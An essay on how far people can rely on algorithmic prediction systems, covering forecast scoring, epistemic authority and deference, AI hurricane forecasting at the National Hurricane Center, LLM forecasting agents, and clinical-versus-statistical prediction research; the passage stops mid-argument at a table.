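# Algorithmic prediction systems as sources of knowledge: authority, accountability and the delegation of judgement

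## What it means to rely on a prediction

A prediction system is a computer system that outputs a statement or a probability about something not yet known, such as where a storm will be in two days or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Weather services and banks have used such systems for decades. Forecasting agents are a newer kind that run on large language models. A user asks about an election or a war, and the agent researches the question and returns a probability with its reasons. In the older arrangement, an analyst turned a system's figures into a forecast. Some systems now produce the forecast themselves, and people act on it.

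Relying on a prediction can mean believing it, acting on it, or arranging for it to trigger an action whether or not anyone checks it. A person can do one of these without the others. For example, a sailor who thinks a gale warning has an even chance of being right may still stay in harbour, because losing a day is much less serious than being caught in a gale at sea.

### What a probability says, and how to score it

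A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance also gives a dry day a 20% chance, so a dry day does not show that the forecast was bad. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who maintain a guide to checking forecasts, notes that this makes a single probability forecast hard to verify. The usual remedy is to collect many forecasts and compare them with what happened.

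The collection can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the predictions are well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. The US National Hurricane Center runs this check every year. Its forecasters assign each area of disturbed weather a chance, in steps of 10%, of becoming a tropical cyclone, and they made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that the two-day forecasts were well calibrated overall, though cyclones formed slightly more often than forecast in the cases given a 70–90% chance. Those probabilities were human judgements, so calibration can be used to test people as well as machines.

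A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a dry day. The Brier score also reflects how well forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

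Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and eight of them happen. The squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each event that happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for each that doesn't. The total is 0.32 + 1.28 = 1.60, so the average is 0.16. Someone who always says 50% averages 0.25 whatever happens, which is worse. Higher probabilities for all ten events would also have done worse, averaging 0.17 at 90% and 0.20 at 100%.

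The general reason takes one line of algebra. If events of some kind happen with frequency *q*, and a forecaster says *p* every time, the average score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term does not depend on the forecast. The second is smallest when *p* equals *q*, meaning the forecaster reports the true frequency. To score below *q*(1 − *q*), the forecaster has to tell the events apart and give them different probabilities. Someone who had given 100% to the eight events that happened and 0% to the other two would have scored zero.

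Brier (1950) proposed his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* because existing schemes tempted weather forecasters to forecast whatever scored well instead of what they thought would happen. He used ten real rain forecasts as an example, from a period when it rained three times. Saying 30% on every occasion would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19, where lower is better. (Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice what the modern formula gives.) His forecasters were still overconfident. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the time when they had put the chance at 80% or more.

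A Brier score means little until it is compared with the score of a simple baseline on the same events. For example, if an event happens once in a hundred cases, a person who predicts 1% every time scores about 0.01, which looks excellent but takes no skill.

### Five jobs for one piece of software

Suppose someone applies for a bank loan, and the bank has software that can estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. The bank can give the software any of five roles.

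1. It supplies data. The software gathers the applicant's payment history, income and existing debts, and a loan officer reads the file and judges the risk herself.
2. It supplies one input among several. The software returns a figure of 12%. The officer sets this beside an interview and a letter from the applicant's employer, and comes to her own estimate.
3. It gives a default that a person may change. The officer opens the file and finds "decline" already filled in. She can override it, perhaps by recording a reason, but if she does nothing it stands.
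4. It issues the prediction itself. The 12% is the bank's estimate, and nobody produces another. A manager still chooses what to do about a 12% risk, which might mean refusing, lending less or asking for a guarantor.
5. It triggers an action without review. The bank has set a cut-off of 10%, the software sends the refusal, and no employee reads the application.

The same model could produce the same 12% in every role but the first. The roles differ in what a person has to do for a mistaken figure to cause harm. An officer with several inputs has to act on the figure for it to have any effect, whereas a filled-in "decline" takes effect unless the officer changes it. With automatic refusal, no officer can intervene, and the applicant can only complain afterwards.

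The five roles cannot be strictly ranked by how much they delegate. A bank that lets software issue the prediction has given up more of the forecasting than a bank that fills in a default answer, but it may have kept more of the decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) summarises a similar, well-known scheme from human-factors research, in which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different degree, so an organisation can automate the analysis completely and leave the choice to people.

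The role also doesn't follow from how good the software is. The hurricane forecasters consult many computer models, some of them very accurate, and then issue their own official forecast, while plenty of much cruder software acts without anyone monitoring it.

### Authority, expertise and command

One possible reason for the loan officer to believe the 12% is that the software is to her roughly what a radiologist is to a patient. Philosophers call such a source an epistemic authority, meaning that it is so much better placed than you to know about some subject that you have special reason to believe it.

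*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts a more exact definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. A is a recognised epistemic authority for a person S, in a given domain, at a given time and for a given goal such as gaining true beliefs, if S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach that goal. A must also have this ability because A is in a substantially better position than S.

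Authority holds between a particular source and a particular person, so software that is an authority for a new loan officer may not be one for a colleague with thirty years in the same town. The person's belief about the source has to be true, which rules out a quack with devoted patients. Authority can also lapse. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, borrows the case of a previously sound doctor who one day tells you to take 4,000 pills a day. The gap between the source and the person also has to be large. Jäger says that if one party is right 80% of the time and the other 78%, we would not normally call the first an authority for the second. How large the gap must be depends on the circumstances, and Jäger (2024), in *False Authorities*, allows that a fairly small one may count when the stakes are high.

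Whether software can be an authority at all is disputed. Jäger's later paper uses the word "source" to leave room for AI systems, without settling whether their authority is borrowed from the people behind them. Lange points out that the answer depends partly on what one requires of authorities in general. Some philosophers require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to communicate reasons for its judgements, while others require only that it be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. Lange thinks some AI systems plausibly meet the weaker requirement.

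Expertise is different from authority. Jäger quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account, on which an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people do, and a very substantial number of true ones in absolute terms. A grandmother who explains to a child how fish breathe is an authority for that child without being an expert on fish. Someone can also be an expert without being an authority for anyone else, as when a specialist cannot or will not help others find things out.

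The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a theoretical authority, whose judgement is a reason to believe something, from a practical authority, whose directive is a reason to do something. One person can be both, like Jäger's example of a fire chief who can give orders because she knows about fires. But a bank can instruct its staff to follow the score whether or not the score is any good. The instruction gives the officer a reason to decline the loan, but no reason to think that the applicant won't repay.

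### Opacity

The officer may have no idea how the software arrived at 12%. A system is opaque when its user cannot follow or check the steps that led to its output. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, whose cases include loan decisions and credit scoring, distinguishes three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the user's lack of technical training, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself.

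Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes computations so fast and complex that no human, including the engineers who built the system, can fully grasp how they reach their results. A court order might end secrecy, and a course in statistics might make up for a lack of training, but neither does much about this kind of opacity.

Opacity and unreliability are different properties. A rule that refuses a loan to everyone born on a Tuesday is completely transparent, but it is a poor guide to who will repay. Opacity removes one way of finding out whether a system is reliable, and of noticing when it handles a particular case badly.

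### Handing over the prediction and keeping the decision

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation to an AI agent as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegation involves more than dividing up work, because the delegator must also assign responsibility and authority, which involves accountability for the outcome. Delegating a judgement therefore means handing it to another person or system while keeping some duty to answer for the result.

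A bank can delegate a prediction to software and still make the lending decision itself. Two lenders might both accept, without adjustment, the software's estimate that an applicant has a 12% risk of default. The first makes $1,000 if the customer repays and loses $9,000 if the customer defaults. It profits on average only when the risk is below 10%, so it refuses the loan. The second makes $2,000 or loses $8,000, so it breaks even at 20% and lends. The same applies to weather forecasts, where the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research notes that users with different costs and losses do best by acting at different probabilities.

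When refusal is automatic, somebody still makes that decision, but makes it once, for every future applicant, by choosing the 10% cut-off. Prediction and decision aren't entirely separate either, since somebody also had to choose what counts as failing to repay, for example one missed payment or a total loss, before the system could predict it.

How much it is sensible to delegate depends on the task as well as the system. The task features that Tomašev and colleagues list include how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. Loan decisions are hard to check because years may pass before a borrower fails to pay. Whether a refusal is easy to undo depends on the bank, since the applicant needs to be able to reach an employee with the power to reverse it.

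That leaves the duty to answer. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A loan officer stands in this relationship to her manager, and the bank to a regulator or a court. The software might list the factors behind the 12%, but it has no job or money to lose, so a person or an organisation has to face any consequences. Some philosophers argue that where a system has learned its own rules, there may be nobody who can fairly be made to face the consequences, a problem they call the responsibility gap.

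### Three questions and four positions

Anyone who relies on a prediction system faces three questions: what to believe given the prediction, whether to hand over the judgement, and who is accountable if it turns out wrong. The first belongs to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, while the other two also involve ethics and law. Answering one question does not settle the others. For example, the officer could fully accept the 12% and still think a person should read the application before anyone refuses it.

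There are four competing views on how far people should defer to such predictions. Preemptionists hold that when a source has a clearly better record than yours, its verdict should replace your own reasons. Defenders of the total evidence view hold that the verdict is a weighty reason, which you should combine with your other reasons. Others hold that a prediction system is an instrument like a thermometer, not an authority, and that people may trust it as far as it is reliable. Still others hold that certain judgements about people should not be left to a prediction system, however accurate.

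## How systems went from helping analysts to making the prediction

The more of the predicting a system does, the more it matters how far people should defer to it. Since 2025, hurricane forecasters in the United States have come to rely heavily on an AI model, although a person still writes every official forecast. Forecasting agents produce the entire forecast themselves.

### How a specialist builds a hurricane forecast

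The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast every six hours for each tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Each forecast gives the storm's position and strongest sustained wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead.

In an example from Cangialosi and colleagues, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) releases a forecast at 3 p.m. Universal Time based on conditions at noon, which gives the specialist on duty three hours to prepare it. The main American global weather model doesn't finish its noon run until about 4 p.m. The NHC therefore takes the 6 a.m. run and shifts it so that the storm's predicted noon position matches its actual one.

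The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists more than 40 models and aids. Dynamical models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, often on a supercomputer. Statistical models do not use the physics and are based on how past storms behaved, given details such as their location and date. Some models combine both.

No physical model is best at predicting both a storm's track and its strength. Global models predict track well because large-scale air currents steer the storm, but their grids are too coarse to capture what happens near the eye, which largely determines strength. Regional models have finer grids and predict strength better but track worse, as Cangialosi tells users of NHC forecasts in *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*.

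Specialists therefore rely on consensus aids, which combine several models. The simplest kind averages the models' forecasts. If one model puts a storm 60 miles too far west and another puts it 40 miles too far east, their average is only 10 miles too far west. A more elaborate aid, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and is designed to correct the model's usual errors.

The specialist then judges which models are predicting this storm well, blends their forecasts, and compares the result with the forecast from six hours earlier. The public mostly sees the outcome as a cone on a map. The NHC draws the cone from circles around the storm's predicted positions. Each circle is wide enough to have contained two-thirds of the NHC's forecast errors over the previous five years. In the Atlantic in 2026, the circle for three days ahead has a radius of 95 nautical miles (176 km).

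### What an AI weather model does differently

Physical and AI models both start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A physical model then solves equations to work out what happens next, while an AI model applies relationships it has learned from decades of past weather. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the two make different types of errors and so are useful together.

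The AI model that the NHC has relied on most comes from Google DeepMind. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper by researchers at Google and forecasters at the NHC and elsewhere, describes how it works. The model takes the world's weather at two moments six hours apart and predicts the weather six hours later. It then feeds each prediction into the next step to forecast up to 15 days ahead. Random variation at each step makes every run differ, so 50 runs give a range of possible outcomes. The NHC uses their average as a single forecast.

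During training, the developers scored the model with the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold, such as winds above 50 knots, above 51 knots and so on. To score well, the model has to produce runs that vary about as widely as the real outcomes, rather than predicting only the average.

The choice of training data mattered too. Most AI weather models learn from records that divide the atmosphere into squares about 28 km across. Squares of that size blur the violent winds near a storm's eye, so a model trained only on these records will predict storms that are too weak. Alet and colleagues trained theirs on about 20 terabytes of such records and a database of about 10 megabytes that gives the actual wind speeds of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones.

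Other AI models, which lack a remedy of this kind, have predicted storms' tracks better than their strength. The European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks better than its physical model in 2025 but had basically no skill at predicting strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, describe a persistent tendency among AI models to underestimate storms. Fine-tuning on newer data doesn't necessarily correct this. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes* (2026) tested two fine-tuned AI models on the storms of 2025 and found that they beat the European centre's physical system on track in most storms but still predicted winds that were too weak.

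AI models are also much faster. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that a single 15-day forecast takes under a minute on one of Google's specialised chips, and the company now produces 1,000 scenarios for each storm. An outcome with a 1% chance would appear in about ten of them, whereas a set of 50 could easily miss it.

The model is fast, but it still depends on physical modelling, and its forecasts are harder to explain. Its starting conditions come from the European centre's conventional analysis, and much of its training data comes from earlier physical modelling. Michael Lowry, a meteorologist who has advised the NHC, says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that nobody knows why such a model gets a given forecast right or wrong. Google DeepMind, which developed it, says it is an open research question how the model predicts storm strength so well from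 such coarse data. The company has published the model's code, but the code doesn't explain why a given forecast succeeds or fails.

### The 2025 season

The NHC first used the new AI models in live forecasting in 2025. Hogsett describes the season as one of experimentation, and some models' output did not always arrive in time. Even so, the NHC referred to DeepMind's model in many of its written forecast discussions, particularly those on Hurricane Melissa (Michigan Public, 2025).

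While Hurricane Melissa was still a Category 1 storm with 80 mph winds, NHC specialists forecast that it would reach Category 5, the top of the scale. They had never forecast a Category 5 so early in a hurricane's growth, and according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, they relied largely on DeepMind's model to do it. Melissa did reach Category 5 and devastated parts of Jamaica.

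One storm says little about a model's general accuracy. The NHC's annual report measures every forecast of the season against the storm's path and strength as analysts reconstruct them afterwards. It also calculates skill, which is the percentage improvement over a simple baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For tracks, the baseline is a statistical model that uses the storm's recent motion, location, date and strength, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, official forecasts for 48 hours ahead were wrong by 53.4 nautical miles on average, and the baseline by 190.6, so the skill was 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72%. Dividing by the baseline's error helps to account for some storms being easier to predict than others.

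To compare the models fairly, Cangialosi and colleagues used only the occasions when every model had a forecast, so the official figures below differ a little from the one above. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
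| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 34.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 46.7 | 42.0 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours, in the report's words. "Slightly" fits the skill figures better than the errors. At 48 hours the model's skill was 78%, against 74% for the official forecast, but its average error was 16% smaller. By 120 hours the official forecast was ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the two were about level up to 36 hours, and the model then excelled from 48 to 120 hours, with errors up to 27% smaller. The official forecasts themselves broke accuracy records that season.

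The specialists' official forecast of wind speed in the Atlantic had smaller errors than DeepMind's model at four of the eight lead times, tied at one and had larger errors at three. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at all eight.

Some press accounts claimed more than these numbers support. Norcross wrote for FOX Weather, in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, that the model had produced the best forecast of 2025 for both track and strength. The claim about strength doesn't hold at all for the eastern Pacific, and it holds for fewer than half of the Atlantic lead times.

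In 2025, DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts at most lead times. Yet in June 2026 the Center still told readers on its public pages that its official forecasts have smaller errors, on average, than any individual model. That was true of the older models over 2023–25.

The comparison also has limits. DeepMind's model wasn't available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific, and the five-day figures rest on just 59 and 49 forecasts. The official forecasts also weren't independent of the model. Specialists could consult its output before issuing their own forecast, so some of the official accuracy may be due to the model.

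### The 2026 season

In 2026 the NHC added DeepMind's model to three of its consensus aids, one each for track, strength and the extent of a storm's winds. The track aid is a plain average of up to six models, so when all six are available, DeepMind's counts for one-sixth, however good its record is. HCCA, the aid that weights models by past performance, doesn't include it.

The *Nature* paper appeared in August. Alet and colleagues retrained the model for each test year on data that stopped at the end of the year before, so it could not have learned from the storms they tested it on. Across 2023 and 2024, its five-day track forecasts had an average error of 230 km. The European centre's physical system, the leading one for tracks, had an average error of 370 km at five days and reached 230 km at about three and three-quarter days. The AI model therefore gave about 30 hours' more warning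 at the same accuracy. In forecasting storm strength, it also gained about a day or more over a leading regional model. Some of the NHC staff who write the annual verification report are co-authors of the paper, so this was a joint evaluation by the model's makers and users rather than an outside audit.

The model kept its lead in forecasting storm tracks in live use. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, its track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official five-day forecasts. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as those of specialist models, and HCCA's were the most accurate.

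Three days before Hurricane Isaias made landfall, the leading physical models predicted it would come ashore near Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's model predicted Florida. The specialists followed DeepMind's model closely from their first advisory, issued before the storm had a name, and forecast a Category 2 hurricane when many physical models predicted a weaker storm. Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, told KSL that the physical models had been inconsistent, while the AI models had changed less from run to run and had so far been fairly reliable.

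Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm. It killed at least four people and cut power to more than 670,000 customers, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026). DeepMind's model had predicted the track correctly. But Brennan said the official forecast was 20–40% more accurate on the storm's strength, and that the model had done poorly on the track of another hurricane, Simon, in the eastern Pacific. Specialists who copied the model throughout would have been less accurate on Isaias's strength and Simon's track.

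### Why a person still writes the forecast

Hogsett gives a "resounding 'no'" to the question of whether AI will replace the human forecaster. He argues that no model is perfect, that the number of models is growing quickly, and that somebody has to know their strengths and weaknesses. This justifies keeping experts on staff, but it doesn't show that their changes improve a good model's forecast.

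Dan Brown, who heads the NHC's forecasting operations, gives a more specific reason in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). He says that specialists work out a storm's current structure from live aircraft and satellite data, and that an algorithm does not do this. He adds that individual models can "wildly flip" between one run and the next.

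Steadiness matters because officials use these forecasts to order evacuations, and a predicted landfall that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to plan around. The specialists prefer to change the forecast gradually, and Local 10 notes that they knowingly give up some accuracy to do so. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had smaller track errors overall, but its predictions shifted much more than the official forecast. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

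The NHC has also measured this steadiness, and found that its four- and five-day forecasts for 2023–25 changed less between cycles than those of the main global models and HCCA. That comparison did not include DeepMind's model, though, and with Isaias the AI models' consistency persuaded the specialists to follow them. Steadiness can therefore be a reason for human control or for relying on AI, depending on the storm.

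The remaining reason is that a forecast has to be turned into warnings. People in a storm's path need to know about flooding, wind damage and when to leave, and a line on a map shows little of that. Cangialosi shows his audience DeepMind's forecast for Melissa and asks whether it gives enough information to make decisions. This argument would hold even if the AI model's track were always the best available.

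### How a forecasting agent works

Forecasting agents try to answer questions for which there are no equations, such as whether a government will fall or a central bank will cut interest rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines the method of a leading system built by the company Cassi AI. For a question about an interest rate cut by June, the steps would be roughly as follows.

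1. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones, such as how the bank's committee voted last time and where inflation is heading, and writes search queries for them.
2. The system runs the searches and collects recent articles and data.
3. It filters out whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
4. Several language models read what is left, and each produces a probability with its reasoning.
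5. Another language model analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

Designs vary. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which the model chooses each search based on the results of earlier ones, so an unexpected article can redirect the research. A supervising agent then reconciles the separate forecasts, and a statistical step adjusts the resulting probability.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, gives some idea of which steps help. Searching repeatedly worked better than searching once. In one tournament in autumn 2025, 86% of the winners combined several forecasts. Agents that used more research services also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42, though this may be because their makers put more effort into everything else too.

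The statistical adjustment is easiest to follow in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A common version, called Platt scaling, works like this:

new odds = *c* × (old odds)*ᵃ*

The developers choose *a* and *c* to fit past forecasts whose outcomes they know. If those forecasts were too close to 50%, *a* will be above 1, which moves new forecasts further from 50%. With *a* = 1.5 and *c* = 1, for example, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, and one of 30% becomes 22%. The review reports that recalibration of this kind improved agents' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The final number can therefore differ from the one the written reasons were meant to support.

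### One forecast, from question to answer

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes trying an agent from the company FutureSearch. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander asked the agent how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040.

Within two minutes, the agent had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it returned a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Its explanation was that several difficult things would all have to happen. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of work on vaccines had failed. The project's schedule left little time for trials and approval before 2040, and people might not bother with regular nasal sprays to avoid a mild illness. Another reason was that the United States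 doesn't routinely count colds across the population, so even a real fall in colds might be hard to demonstrate.

Alexander then put the question to an agent from another company, Preseen, which returned 8.8%. He also asked a superforecaster, someone whose record in forecasting tournaments is among the best, and she gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question's ambiguous wording. The agreement shows that the first agent's answer was not an outlier, but nobody can score any of the three forecasts until 2040.

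The difference in cost is clearer. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of human superforecasters for such a question would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so only a few institutions do it, for a few important questions. An automated forecast costs $8, so a person can order one while reading the news.

### Who uses the agents

By July 2026, the scores of several AI agents on one leading forecasting benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic, a start-up, says that some of its customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions. It also supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in that company's industry, and has worked for the British government. These accounts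 come from the companies' founders, who have an interest in making demand look strong, and they don't show how much weight any customer gives to the forecasts.

Preseen's founders used their own system to bet on Kalshi, a market where people trade on the outcomes of future events. They turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months.

Researchers have started to put the agents' forecasts next to human ones. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published probabilities and written reasons from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Readers can compare them with forecasts from the community on the website Metaculus and, for six events, with those of experts. But Mantic's forecasts date from 16 June, while the experts could answer until 27 July, so a gap may reflect up to six weeks of news rather than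 a difference in judgement.

### Where the two cases fall among the five roles

At the NHC, DeepMind's model is one input among several, the second of the five roles that software could play in the bank's loan decision. It isn't a default, because no forecast goes out unless a specialist acts. The model's role is still that of an input, but its influence has grown a great deal. The specialists followed it closely for Isaias even though its forecast differed from those of the leading physical models, and they could have decided otherwise.

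Google has also posted the same model's live forecasts on its public website since June 2025. Visitors get the prediction directly from the model rather than through a specialist, although Google refers them to their national weather service for official forecasts and warnings.

A forecasting agent normally issues the prediction itself. Its forecast can also serve as one input, as it does for a reader who compares the columns on Bright Line Watch's page, or trigger an action without review, if a trader lets the agent place bets automatically. Astral Codex Ten describes agents that can bet on hundreds of markets a week, and a person would struggle to check each bet at that pace.

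Even when an agent makes the prediction, its user can choose not to believe it. Alexander asked the same two agents how likely a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI was, a cause his own movement was putting money and effort into. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He admitted that this looked bad for someone who expected other people to be too stubborn to trust such forecasts. But he didn't give up on the treaty, and decided that the question was probably outside what the agents are good at.

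## The view that the better record should replace your own judgement

Scott Alexander kept working for his treaty even though two forecasting agents gave it almost no chance. Preemptionists think people should be slow to persist against such forecasts, because they hold that the verdict of a source with a clearly better record should replace your own reasons. The view comes from philosophy, but much of the evidence that makes it attractive comes from psychologists, who compared experts with simple formulas long before forecasting agents existed.

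### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of turning information into a prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes them by how the information is combined. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the case over informally, sometimes with colleagues, while the mechanical method uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation. The term "clinical" also covers judgements outside medicine, such as a loan officer's impression from reading a file.

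Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared a formula's predictions with those of experts. After a correction to the scoring of one study, the formula had done at least as well as the experts in all of them. In one, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared predictions of how well 162 university freshmen would do. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a clerk produced the statistical predictions from an equation with two variables, the student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test. The counsellors had both figures, an interview and other material, but their predictions were no better.

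By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the field in the journal *Science*, there were nearly 100 such studies, and the pattern had hardly changed. One of their examples was a test by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 judges used the results of a personality questionnaire to decide whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Some of the judges were psychologists with long experience of the questionnaire. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them 67%. A rule that added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time.

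The largest comparison, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled the results of 136 earlier studies of human health and behaviour. The outcomes included criminal reoffending, success at work and whether shoppers would redeem a coupon. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Experts did better in only 6%, according to Rona-Tas (2020), in *Predicting the Future*. Neither method was clearly ahead in about half of the studies.

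The research shows that experts seldom beat formulas, though not that formulas usually win by a wide margin. That is enough for a practical argument in favour of formulas, because a formula takes almost no time to apply once it exists, whereas an expert has to spend time on every case.

### Why simple formulas did well

Dawes, Faust and Meehl pointed out that a formula always gives the same answer to the same information, while a person's answer varies with tiredness, recent experience and the order in which the facts come up. A well-made formula also weights each fact by how well it has predicted the outcome in the past, while a loan officer who has just dealt with a large default by a self-employed borrower may count self-employment too heavily for the next month.

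Inconsistency makes a person's estimates less accurate even when they are right on average. Suppose that 30% of a certain kind of borrower default. An officer who always says 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If her mood leads her to say 10% half the time and 50% the other half, her average estimate is still 30%, but each estimate is off by 0.2. This adds 0.2² = 0.04 to her score, raising it to 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time.

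In 2002 the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout wrote that 50 years of such results should be enough to settle the matter. When experts say they know something the formula leaves out, Bishop and Trout reply, according to Rona-Tas, that anything an expert can put into words can be added to the formula as another variable. This works for facts that come up often, but not for a rare and decisive one, such as the broken leg that keeps a regular cinema-goer at home in Meehl's own exception.

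People also build the formulas, choosing the predictors and deciding how to measure them and how to handle missing data. Rona-Tas complains that the researchers who staged these contests kept this work out of sight. The studies therefore compare judgement used once, to design a rule, with judgement used afresh on every case. The rule still has a real advantage, because its designers can test it on thousands of past cases before anyone relies on it.

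A forecasting agent may lack the formula's consistency, because the language models inside it can give different probabilities for the same question on different runs. Most successful agents combine several forecasts, which averages out some of that variation.

### The track-record argument

The philosophical argument started as an account of political authority. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, held that the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you will do better, by the reasons that already apply to you, if you follow that person's directions than if you try to act on those reasons yourself. One of his examples was an investor whose financial adviser has a better record than she does. If she sometimes follows her own view of when to sell, she will do worse than the adviser. If she always follows the advice, in Raz's words as Jäger quotes them, "my rate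 of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority".

*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) applies this to belief. Her preemption thesis is that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces my other relevant reasons instead of adding to them. My justification for treating someone this way is my own conscientious judgement that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself.

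Zagzebski thinks a person can defer to others and keep her independence. A person who takes charge of her own beliefs will notice that some people are better placed than she is, and deferring to them is then her own decision. Zagzebski also accepts that a satellite navigation system can be an authority, though a weaker kind than a person because there is no trust between it and the driver.

Lange extends the thesis to the outputs that a recognised artificial authority gives within its domain. He calls this view AI preemptionism and later rejects it, but he thinks the case for deference looks even better here than with human experts, since some narrow systems don't get tired and can improve much faster than a person. He adds that they work without social or economic pressure. That is true of the software, but the company selling it may have a financial interest in the answers.

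The argument can be set out like this:

1. On questions of a certain kind, the system is right more often than you are.
2. When you and the system disagree on such a question, you cannot tell in advance whether this is one of the times when you are right.
3. Your aim is to be right as often as possible.
4. Therefore you should adopt the system's answer to every question of that kind, and not let your own reasons change it.

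### The arithmetic

Suppose that the system answers 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly and you answer 70% correctly. Suppose also that your errors are independent, meaning that you are no more likely to be wrong on the questions that the system gets wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, the results would be:

| | You are right | You are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | 595 | 255 |
| System is wrong | 105 | 45 |

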